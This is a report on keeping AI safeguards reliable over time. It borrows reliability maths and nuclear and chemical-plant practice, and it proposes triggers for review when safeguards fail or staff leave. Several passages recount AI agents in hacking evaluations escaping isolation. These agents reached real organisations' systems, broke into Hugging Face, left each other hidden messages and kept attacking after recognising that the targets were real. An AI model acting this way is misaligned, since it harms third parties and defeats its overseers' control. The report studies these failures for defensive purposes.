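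A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how little protection may be left when a safeguard is removed. The institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with open internet access and without the classifiers that normally block hacking. OpenAI reports that the model took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into a simulated network. The institute thinks one possible cause is that nobody had explicitly told the model what it could and couldn't do on the internet.

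One fault can disable several safeguards. If the classifier and the monitor both receive messages from a program that cuts off long texts, a dangerous request at the end of a long message will not reach either of them. Testing each safeguard separately with short messages would not reveal this fault.

### Failures that stay hidden until a test

Some safeguards give no sign that they have failed. An automatic stop for a training run, for example, does nothing on an ordinary day, whether or not it works. Reliability engineers use a simple formula to estimate the share of time that such a safeguard is out of action, which they call its unavailability:

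average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If a safeguard fails once in ten years (0.1 failures a year) and the company tests it every year, its average unavailability is 5% (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2). With monthly tests it is about 0.4% (0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2).

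If the classifier failed completely at this rate and nobody noticed between tests, about 1.95% of attacks would get past both safeguards on average with yearly tests, and 1.08% with monthly ones. Monthly tests would remove most of the extra risk, but only under several assumptions:

- *Failures occur at a low, constant rate.* Software tends to fail when someone changes it, so the company should also test after every change. It may not know the rate either. Two years without a failure are still compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 a year (3 ÷ 2), fifteen times the figure above.
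- *The safeguard worked at the start.* A safeguard that engineers set up wrongly is out of action from the first day until somebody runs a test that can reveal it. Anthropic's classifiers missed its contractors' conversations in this way.
- *The test finds every failure.* Suppose monthly tests find only 80% of failures, and the rest stay hidden until a thorough inspection every three years. The first group contributes about 0.3% to the unavailability and the second contributes 3% (0.02 × 3 ÷ 2). Switching to weekly tests would barely help.
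- *Repairs are immediate.* If each repair takes a week, unavailability rises by about 0.2 percentage points, nearly half as much again as the monthly figure.
- *Attacks are no more likely while the safeguard is down.* This is often false for AI. A persistent attacker, or an AI agent that keeps testing the limits of its environment, may try every day until the safeguard fails.

Testing two safeguards on the same day makes them more likely to be down at the same time. If each fails independently at a rate of 0.1 a year and the company tests both on the same day each year, each is down about 5% of the time and both are down together about 0.33% of the time. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives 0.25%, which is too low because both are most likely to be down just before the test. Testing them six months apart reduces the figure to about 0.21%.

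Suppose that one failure in ten disables both safeguards at once. If both are tested yearly on the same day, these shared failures would leave both down 0.5% of the time (0.01 × 1 ÷ 2), more than all the separate failures that happen to overlap. Testing the safeguards six months apart would halve this, provided that whoever finds the first fault also checks the other safeguard. Removing the shared weakness would be better. OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping but independent controls for each security goal.

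### Starting a clock

Once somebody discovers a failure, the company has to decide how long it can keep operating. American nuclear plants settle this in advance with *limiting conditions for operation*, which are part of a plant's licence and specify the equipment that must work for the reactor to keep running. When a listed item is out of service, the plant has a limited time to restore it. Under the standard rules for many reactors, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to restore it, though some plants have permission to take longer. A plant that loses both has two hours to restore one of them. If the plant misses the deadline, operators must begin shutting the reactor down.

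Nobody has to settle whether the plant seems safe without the generator. But the time limit starts only when staff discover the fault, so it doesn't cover the time the fault went unnoticed. Plants therefore also have to test the equipment at set intervals, and equipment that fails a test generally counts as out of service.

Equipment often degrades without failing completely. If a pump starts to leak, the licensed operators on shift have to judge whether it can still do what the plant's safety analysis requires of it. This judgment is called an *operability determination*. If it can, the pump can stay in service until somebody repairs it. Otherwise, a time limit for fixing it starts, even if the pump still runs.

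Operators must also consider whatever the pump depends on, such as its power supply. By the same standard, the invented company's monitor is out of service if its alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Operators have to assume that an accident happens, so they can't call a pump operable on the grounds that an accident is unlikely this week. Similarly, an AI company shouldn't accept "nobody has attacked us since May" as a reason to leave a weak classifier alone, particularly because it might not have noticed an attack.

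Record 31 requires the classifier to stop 95% of attacks, so a classifier that stops 85% would fail such a test. Lind could decide in advance that the company has 24 hours to restore the classifier before restricting access to version A.

The time limits that nuclear plants set for degraded safeguards may be too long for AI, because attackers can time their attempts. A pipe is no more likely to burst when the generator is broken, but an attacker who notices that a classifier is off can make all their attempts before it is restored. If the classifier were off for three days a year and attacks were spread evenly, the share getting through would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%. If an attacker made every attempt during those three days, each would have a 20% chance of getting through. The time limit should be shorter for any safeguard whose absence an attacker could detect.

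### Bhopal and the case for counting impairments together

When each fault has its own time limit, a dangerous combination of faults can go unnoticed. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside, releasing a cloud of toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, which others dispute, but the plant was supposed to have several protections against a runaway reaction, whatever its cause.

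- A refrigeration system should have kept the chemical cold and slowed the reaction. Managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda. It was on standby.
- A flare tower should have burned off gas that the scrubber missed. Workers had disconnected it for maintenance.
- Water sprays should have knocked down any remaining gas. They couldn't reach the height at which it escaped.

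By several accounts, shutting down the refrigeration disabled another safeguard, the temperature alarm, because the tank was then routinely warmer than the alarm's setting.

A manager could have defended some of these outages individually by pointing to the other protections. For example, the flare tower could be down for maintenance because the plant had a scrubber. That argument fails if the person responsible for the scrubber is relying on the flare tower. Working equipment might not have prevented the disaster, since the release was far larger than the scrubber was designed to handle. But a limit on how many protections could be out of service at once would have given the plant a reason to repair them, or to store less of the chemical, before the water got in.

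The same reasoning applies to partial failures. Suppose the invented company's classifier miss rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the monitor's rises from 20% to 30%, and reviewers ignore a tenth of the alerts. Each fault alone would raise the share of attacks that get through from 1% to 1.4% or 1.5%. Together they would raise it to about 2.8% (7.5% × 37%), because the monitor and its reviewers would stop only 63% (70% × 90%) of the attacks that reach them and miss the other 37%.

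Three teams could each decide, correctly, that their own fault was tolerable, even though the combined risk was too high. The company can avoid this by keeping one list of every weakened or disabled safeguard, including those that testers have switched off, and recalculating the combined risk whenever somebody adds an entry.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a safeguard that was missing for months. Anthropic was testing how well its models could hack into simulated networks. It told the models in written instructions that they had no internet access, but some of the machines were connected. In six test runs, the earliest in April, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they obtained credentials and reached a database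 with several hundred rows of real data.

The false condition was that the test machines couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments. Anthropic had deliberately run these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public models, a practice it describes as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

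The same error also weakened the models' safety training. Because the instructions ruled out internet access, the models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plausible for much of what happened, but in all four of its runs Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic is cautious about drawing lessons from this difference because there were so few runs.

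Either company could have discovered the open connection by trying to load a public web page from one of the machines. Neither noticed it until Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account hadn't noticed the intrusions.

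Reading a random sample of the records would have been a poor way to find the intrusions. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed involved one, so reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Having every machine automatically attempt an outside connection before each test would have taken seconds. A count of outside connections during the tests, which should always have been zero, would have caught any route that opened later.

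Anthropic lists similar checks among the measures that could have helped. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's tests also relied on isolation, but its staff had more warning. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a hacking test. At least two of the tests' isolation conditions did not hold. Agents that were supposed to have no internet access could get it, and agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving each other messages on an internal service. Both had been happening since May.

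| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know the significance of this |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led to evidence that someone had taken control of the internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
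| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity, six days after the agents' last known intrusion into Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says they "could have".

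The alert of 27 June was probably the best opportunity for a review. Responders had already connected the message board with the test, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. They then had to decide whether what they had seen was serious enough to stop the test. If the test's approval had listed "agents on different tasks can't communicate" as a condition, they could have answered the easier question of whether that was still true.

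The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to judge. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the next day agents found a previously unknown one. Checking the repairs would not have revealed it. But OpenAI now had evidence that its models could find new weaknesses in the service, so repairing the old ones was not enough to justify claiming again that the sandbox would hold. Reviewers could have asked at that point whether to continue without other protections.

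Several safeguards were missing. OpenAI had not applied the instructions and automatic checks it uses in its products. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning also didn't cover these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

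OpenAI could have detected the lapse earlier by counting connections to the internet and messages between separate tests, both of which should have been zero. It could also have tracked the share of tests that its reasoning monitors covered, which was already zero for these tests before any agent did anything wrong.

### OpenAI's network-filter gap

By September, OpenAI had a safety case with explicit conditions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as writing that it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. On 20 September, an agent in a training run used a gap in the network filter to send questions to a public chatbot.

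The first condition was therefore false. The second seems to have held at least partly, since a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. But staff expected the run to stop automatically and it didn't, and they were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts may not have applied to this one, but a company should know which alerts its rule covers before the agent starts running.

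OpenAI's network engineers could have found the gap by testing every type of connection out of the training environment, instead of checking only that the main route was closed. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It could test the automatic stop by triggering a fake alert during a run and timing how long the run takes to end. This would also show whether the staff on duty agree about who can stop a run.

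The written assumptions helped OpenAI identify what had failed, and it stopped the affected run and paused other work on its most capable models. But a written assumption can still be wrong, and other gaps may remain after one is closed. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training resumed on 1 October and that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

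### Indicators and trigger levels

OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident include specific limits that other developers could copy, such as 30 minutes to notify someone or pause a run. A developer that exceeds one of these limits should review why its response was slow as well as what caused the alert. The right limit depends on the threat. Thirty minutes is short if an attacker needs a day to learn anything useful, but an AI agent can do a great deal in that time.

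The illustrative levels below are for the invented company, and other developers would need their own.

| Safeguard | Indicator | Level that triggers a review | Where the level comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Share of 400 new test attacks stopped | Below 93% | Illustrative |
| Limits on exemptions | Share of traffic that skips a safeguard | Above 1%, or any exemption without an end date | Illustrative |
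| Human review of alerts | Share of planted attacks that reviewers act on | Below 90% in a month | Illustrative |
| Isolated test or training environment | Automatic attempts to connect to the internet | Any success | Follows from the assumption in OpenAI's September safety case |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning | Share of tool-using training and test runs covered, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Any run without monitoring | Follows from OpenAI's requirement |
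| Alert system | Time from detecting worrying activity to notifying staff | Over 30 minutes | OpenAI's goal |
| Response to the most severe alerts | Time since staff received the alert, if they haven't shown it to be false | 30 minutes, when they should also pause the activity | OpenAI's rule |
| Automatic stop | Time from a planted alert to the end of the run | Over five minutes | Illustrative |
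| Two safeguards against the same harm | Number out of service | One for 24 hours, or both at any time | Illustrative, adapted from nuclear practice |
| All safeguards together | Estimated share of attacks that get through | Above 2% | Illustrative |

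## When departures and reorganisations should trigger a review

T. Adeyemi checks three of the invented company's four original indicators. If he leaves and nobody takes over, the classifier and the monitor will keep running, but the approval will lapse because the company will no longer know whether three of the approval's conditions hold.

### What leaves with a person

People who leave take unwritten reasons with them. The company could ask L. Brandt about the exempt accounts only because she agreed to an interview. Reconstructing a decision without such help takes longer. Some former employees don't feel free to talk. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, but someone bound by such an agreement might well refuse to discuss a doubtful decision.

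The skill of running a safeguard is harder to hand over than the reason for having it. After a few hundred alerts, M. Hale may recognise an attacker from the order of their questions. A replacement could answer every alert within an hour and still dismiss some that Hale would have acted on. Planted attacks could show whether the replacement is missing attacks that Hale would have caught.

The authority to object can also be lost when someone leaves. J. Marsh's doubts about version A went into Record 31 partly because Marsh had enough standing for people to listen. A junior tester who takes over the job may have the same doubts but no place at the approval meeting. The company would then record fewer objections, which could be mistaken for an improvement in its safeguards.

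Ownership of a validity condition is the easiest of these to transfer, but someone has to remember to do it. Recording a job title next to the owner's name helps only while someone holds that job.

### Departures, turnover and reorganisation

Companies usually notice when they lose one key person, because the person resigns and a manager looks for a replacement. But if the manager works from the job description, the replacement will take over only the duties it lists.

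Steady turnover is easier to miss. *Why is organisational change an issue?*, a web page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that change can affect even organisations that seem static, for example as their staff get older. Suppose eight people at the invented company understood why it approved version A, and a quarter of those remaining leave each year. About three are left after three years (8 × 0.75^3 = 3.4), and about two after five. No single departure looks serious, so the company should compare today's team with the one that made the decision, not with last month's.

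When a company dissolves a team, its members may all keep their jobs without anyone being assigned to combine their results. Suppose the invented company splits its testers between two departments, one for the classifier and one for the monitor. Both departments could report that they met their targets without either having to repeat Marsh's test of the two safeguards together.

Merging roles can give one person too much work and remove a check. If R. Lind ran testing as well as research, she would manage Marsh, whose job is to criticise her approvals. Marsh could still object, but Lind would decide on Marsh's promotion. A merger can also help, because testers who work alongside researchers may hear about a new model's problems sooner. The company could keep that benefit and the check by asking someone outside Lind's department to write the dissent.

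Even a change meant to improve safety, such as Anthropic moving staff to safety work, can leave gaps in their former teams.

### How hazardous industries manage reorganisations

Chemical plants, railways and nuclear sites use a method called management of organisational change. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) describes the method and illustrates the need for it with a fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, which killed five employees in 1992. Workers were cleaning a vessel containing potentially unstable sludge. After a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had organised the job, and they reported to an overworked manager. In HSE's experience, companies often analysed changes to their organisation less thoroughly than changes to their equipment.

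Suppose the invented company wants to close Hale and Novak's review desk and give the alerts to its customer support team.

1. *Map tasks to people.* The company lists everyone affected, what they do and how long it takes, including duties outside their normal work. It then checks that every task has a place in the new arrangement. HSE recommends involving the staff themselves, because important knowledge and routines are often unrecorded. Here, the mapping might reveal that Novak also checks blocked requests from university laboratories by hand, which no job description mentions.
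2. *Assess the risk.* HSE distinguishes the risks of the new arrangement from the risks of getting there. It also advises testing the arrangement against realistic emergencies. The company could ask what would happen if 30 alerts arrived on a Friday evening while support staff were dealing with an outage.
3. *Hand over.* People with new safety duties need training and experienced supervision, and the company should decide beforehand how it will judge that they are ready. Hale and Novak might stay until the support team acts on at least 90% of planted attacks. HSE warns against cutting staff before this work is complete.
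4. *Check afterwards.* Some effects take six months to a year to appear, so HSE recommends scheduling reviews for then. It also suggests starting measurements before the change, to allow a comparison, and being ready to reverse the decision.

An AI developer should run its first check before six months have passed, because attackers may find the gap much sooner. It could plant test attacks in the first week and still hold the later review.

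The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published a book of guidelines on organisational change in 2013. The guidelines extend the method that plants already used for changes in equipment to changes in staffing, tasks and reporting lines.

### The engineers who moved away from Longford

The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) gives moving specialist staff away from a facility as an example of a large organisational change. Esso did this in 1992, when it moved the engineers at its gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, to its offices in Melbourne, a couple of hours away by road.

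On 25 September 1998, warm oil stopped flowing through part of the plant, and some equipment became so cold that its metal turned brittle. When workers restarted the flow, a heat exchanger broke and the escaping gas caught fire. Two men died and eight were injured. Most of Victoria had no gas for about two weeks.

Esso blamed its operators, but the Royal Commission that investigated the accident concluded in 1999 that the main cause was Esso's failure to give them the knowledge they needed. The operators didn't understand how dangerous it was to put warm oil into equipment that cold. The commission also found that moving the engineers away had deprived operators of what they used to learn from everyday contact with them.

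The commission's conclusion doesn't prove that an engineer on site would have prevented the explosion, because Esso had other weaknesses, including its failure to carry out a planned hazard study of that part of the plant. But the case shows why counting staff isn't enough. The engineers still worked for Esso and the operators could phone them, but operators who don't recognise a danger have no reason to phone. The same could happen if the invented company moved its classifier engineers to another office and Hale and Novak no longer mentioned odd alerts to them over lunch.

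### The truck factor

Programmers measure a project's dependence on a few people by its truck factor, the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated it for 133 popular open-source systems on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

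They first worked out who knew each file well enough to maintain it, using a score based on the file's history:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for anyone else. DL is the number of changes that person made, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Suppose Brandt created a file and made 10 changes, while a colleague made 20. Brandt scores about 5.1 and the colleague about 5.8. Avelino and colleagues counted someone as an author if they scored at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score, so both would count as authors.

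A program then removed the person who had authored the most files, then the next, and so on until more than half the files had no author left. The number of people removed was the truck factor. It was 1 for 45 systems and 2 for another 42, so 65% depended on one or two people. Linux had the highest truck factor, at 57.

Avelino and colleagues received usable answers from developers on 62 projects. Of the 57 who said clearly whether losing their project's main authors would cause trouble, 30 agreed at least partly that it would and 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already survived the loss of their only main author. When asked what would soften such a loss, developers mentioned documentation most often, in 36 answers, followed by an active community, in 15.

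The result also depends on what the program counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 with its installation recipes included and 2 without them. The score can also give too much credit to a file's original author, even one who stopped contributing long ago. AI-written code further complicates the score, because an engineer may submit a file without understanding it well. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code affects these estimates.

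A safety team can calculate a truck factor by counting people instead of analysing code. For a safeguard that needs a minimum number of staff, the truck factor is the number of trained people minus that minimum, plus one. The invented company has two reviewers and needs both to meet its one-hour limit for answering alerts, because Novak can't cover the weekends alone. The truck factor is therefore 1 (2 − 2 + 1), even though two people know how to do the job.

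If each reviewer has a 15% chance of leaving or moving in a given year, a company with two reviewers has a 28% chance (1 − 0.85^2) of losing at least one. With a third reviewer, the chance of falling below two is about 6%, because the company would have to lose at least two of the three. Both figures assume that reviewers leave independently and that no one replaces them during the year. One reorganisation could move all three, so the 6% figure is too low for a company that reorganises often.

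The truck factor also applies to the owners of indicators. If Adeyemi left, three of the four original indicators would have no owner. That is more than half, the threshold Avelino and colleagues used for files, so the indicators' truck factor is also 1. Adeyemi therefore needs a deputy as much as the reviewers need a colleague.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. Its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, lost both its leaders in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dissolved the team and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of future safety work, but he left for Anthropic that August. Schulman said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work and wasn't leaving for lack of support.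 In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

The next major reorganisation came in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI named Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems at the same time, so Heidecke's post was not left vacant.

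The training guidelines that OpenAI issued in September reportedly provide for three vetoes, including one for the head of safety and one for the head or vice-president of research. If Glaese holds the research veto and Jain the safety one, two of the three vetoes belong to Glaese and someone who reports to her. Jain could still block a run that Glaese wanted, but that would be easier if Jain did not report to her.

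In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both accounts describe much the same arrangement, with separate leaders for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said these leaders all report to Jain.

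Who now does the team's work matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word. In 2025 the Preparedness team compiled the Safeguards Report for GPT-5, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. If three leaders each write part of that report today, somebody still has to check whether a weakness in one area undermines an assumption in another. Jain might do that herself or delegate it.

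News of Heidecke's departure came around the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the tests' isolation had been failing since May. A list of departures also can't show that safeguards got worse. A successor may be better at the job, and a company with stable staff may neglect its safeguards for years.

### The departures around October 2026

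David Robinson left OpenAI around the end of September. In a 3 October essay for The Atlantic, which thezvi quotes, he wrote that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He argued that AI companies should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, and said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping such systems safe.

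According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security, real-time monitoring and work with outside evaluators.

OpenAI had not announced a successor to Robinson by 3 October and was still advertising for an editor to oversee its system cards. Robinson had a team, so others probably know how to write the reports. His departure matters more for the framework, because OpenAI was reportedly rewriting it in August. The people rewriting it may want to know why the old thresholds are where they are, and Robinson would have been an obvious person to ask.

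OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a note of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

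The researchers dispute this. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing which information the company meant.

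OpenAI's note doesn't mention who took over the researchers' work. The company did say it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI later described a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood. The relationship with METR therefore continued after Korbak's dismissal, but that doesn't show whether his knowledge was passed on to anyone.

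The same article reports that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside researcher. Their successors can't read those messages once they are deleted. A dismissed employee may also lose access the same day, leaving no time for a handover, so anyone who owns a validity condition needs a deputy already in place.

Little is public about handovers at Anthropic either. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 without giving a specific reason, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

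### Whether developers treat staff loss as a trigger

No published developer framework is known to list the loss of staff as a reason to review an approval. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentions no such trigger. The comparison is only a summary, and companies have since revised some of the frameworks, so it can't rule out that one includes this trigger.

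Some rules come close to requiring a review when staff leave. The EU Code requires signatories to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate human resources, and leaving one person to cover every shift might breach that. xAI's framework assigns "risk owners", so a company could at least notice when one leaves. But a duty to provide enough staff or name an owner does not require a company to reopen an approval when the owner leaves.

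By 2003, according to the Health and Safety Executive, British regulation required nuclear operators to control any change to their structure or resources that might affect safety, and to submit the most significant changes for agreement beforehand. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites had to review their safety reports when an organisational change could significantly affect the control of major accidents.

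### Proposed triggers

The triggers below are proposals, and the figures in them are starting points that a developer should adjust.

| Proposed trigger | What to review | When |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a validity condition leaves or changes jobs | Whether a named successor has accepted the condition and carried out the check once | Before the owner's last day; the same day after a dismissal |
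| A safeguard's truck factor falls to 1 | Staffing and training for that safeguard | Within a week |
| A safeguard has fewer trained staff than it needs | Every approval that relies on it | Immediately |
| Half the people who took part in an approval no longer work on the model | Whether a newcomer can explain the approval from its record | Within a month |
| The company plans to dissolve, split or move a team that runs a safeguard or contributes to approvals | Every task and validity condition the team holds | Before the change, and again after one month and six months |
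| One person starts to manage both those who approve a model and those who challenge the approval | Who can still object, and to whom | Before the next approval |

In most cases the review would be short. If Adeyemi's deputy has already been checking the logs when Adeyemi is on holiday, the company only needs to change the name in the record. If the newcomer can't explain why an hour is fast enough to answer an alert, someone should ask Hale and Novak while they are still at the company.

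### Whether they would fire constantly

A fast-growing company has too many staff changes to hold a safety review for each one. In a company with 1,000 employees, 200 might leave and 300 might move to other teams in a year, or about ten changes a week.

Most of those people don't own a validity condition or run a safeguard. If the company keeps a list of the 40 who do, and they move as often as everyone else, the list will flag about 20 changes a year. HSE recommends such a register for larger organisations, where change can be almost constant, so that they don't have to start each assessment from scratch. Nuclear operators in Britain had to keep one by law. New hires don't trigger reviews just by joining. If growth brings more alerts than two reviewers can handle, the existing response-time indicator should show it.

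The register takes work to keep up to date. It would also help an attacker work out whom to bribe or impersonate, so the company should restrict who can read it. Employees might avoid owning a condition if it made changing jobs harder. The company can reduce this problem by making the manager, not the person leaving, responsible for finding a successor.

If the triggers still fire every week, too many of the company's conditions probably depend on too few people. Raising the threshold would only stop the reminders, while training a second person for each task would also deal with the dependence.

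## What happens once a review is triggered

When a review is triggered, the developer has to decide whether the model stays in use meanwhile, what evidence would be enough to end the review, and who can end it. The developer should settle as much of this as possible beforehand, because once a review starts, a launch is usually waiting on it.

### From trigger to closure

In September, J. Marsh runs the invented company's monthly test of the classifier that protects version A. The classifier stops 364 of 400 new attacks, or 91%. The company reviews the approval whenever the classifier stops fewer than 372, so this result triggers a review.

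1. *Log the trigger.* Marsh records the result, the date and the approvals that rely on the classifier. Anyone at the company can open an entry and nobody can delete one, so a false alarm stays in the log with the reason for dismissing it. Near misses belong there too. thezvi, commenting on OpenAI's September guidelines, wanted an AI's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.
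2. *Screen it.* T. Adeyemi checks whether the result breaks a validity condition. With 364 out of 400, the classifier's true rate probably lies between 88% and 93%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall from 95%. If he couldn't tell, he would treat the condition as broken.
3. *Choose an interim state.* Adeyemi limits version A to laboratories whose identity the company has verified.
4. *Set the scope, the deadline and the conditions for resuming.* The review covers Record 31 and also Record 32, because a stricter classifier might start blocking the university laboratories' ordinary questions again. Adeyemi allows 14 days, after which version A goes off sale if the review is still open. To restore full access, the classifier must stop at least 95% of new attacks, and the best estimate of the share that gets past both safeguards must be no more than 2%. He writes this down before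 any evidence arrives, so that nobody can fit the conditions to the results.
5. *Gather new evidence.* Marsh runs the same attacks against the classifier that R. Lind approved in May. It stops 366, so later adjustments didn't cause the decline. Thirty of the 36 attacks that got through used a disguise that someone published in August. Engineers retrain the classifier, and a tester who hasn't seen the training examples writes 400 new attacks. The classifier stops 384, and the monitor catches 12 of the other 16. The new estimate is 1% (4% × 25%), though with only 16 attacks the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%.
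6. *Decide.* Lind can accept the risk on the old terms, accept it on new ones or withdraw version A. She wants to restore full access. S. Okoro, who heads the company's risk team and reports to the board, checks that the evidence meets the conditions from step 4 and closes the review.
7. *Update the record.* Record 33 replaces Record 31 and adds a condition that the monthly test must include every disguise published up to the month before.
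8. *Tell those affected.* M. Hale and P. Novak need to know about the new disguise, and customer support needs to know that the restriction has ended, or it will keep turning people away. A company that had given a regulator the old justification would also send the new one.

Adeyemi had four interim states to choose from in step 3.

| Interim state | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
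| Continue | The claim behind the failed condition still has a wide margin | An alert waited 70 minutes, but attackers need a day |
| Continue with compensating measures | A temporary protection covers the gap, and someone has tested it | Extra reviewers read all traffic while engineers repair the monitor |
| Restrict | The risk comes from particular users, tools or tasks | Only verified laboratories keep access |
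| Pause | Nobody can say how large the risk is, or a single failure would be intolerable | Version A goes off sale |

Companies will be tempted to overuse compensating measures because these let everyone carry on. Unless a company tests such a measure, it can't know whether staff will make up for the broken safeguard. Hale and Novak could have promised to read more conversations in September, but they had no way to recognise a disguise that nobody had yet identified.

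### Who can pause and who can resume

If Adeyemi restricts version A for a day without good reason, the company loses some sales, but if someone restores access too early, an attacker may learn something that the company can't take back. One person should therefore be able to pause or restrict a model, while resuming should take two people, at least one of whom has nothing to gain from resuming. OpenAI gives many people the power to stop. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once, which makes it harder for any one team to dismiss an alert alone.

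Lind shouldn't be the one to close the review, because she wants version A on sale. Customers and salespeople tell her about the cost of delay every day, but she would learn that she had resumed sales too early only if an attack succeeded and somebody traced it. Even an honest person in that position will tend to accept weak evidence.

Okoro has the opposite problem. Delay doesn't hurt her, so she could keep asking for one more test. The written conditions limit this, because once the evidence meets them, she can refuse closure only by stating a new reason. Lind can also appeal to the chief executive in writing, and the board sees the appeal. If the chief executive overrules Okoro, at least the record shows who did it and why.

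Reviewers can have good reason to work closely with the people they review. When OpenAI put its safety teams under its vice-president of research in July, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that faster training and release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Those challenges are a good reason for safety staff and researchers to gather evidence together, but they don't require the research department to make the final decision on whether the evidence is enough.

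### What a nuclear plant may decide alone

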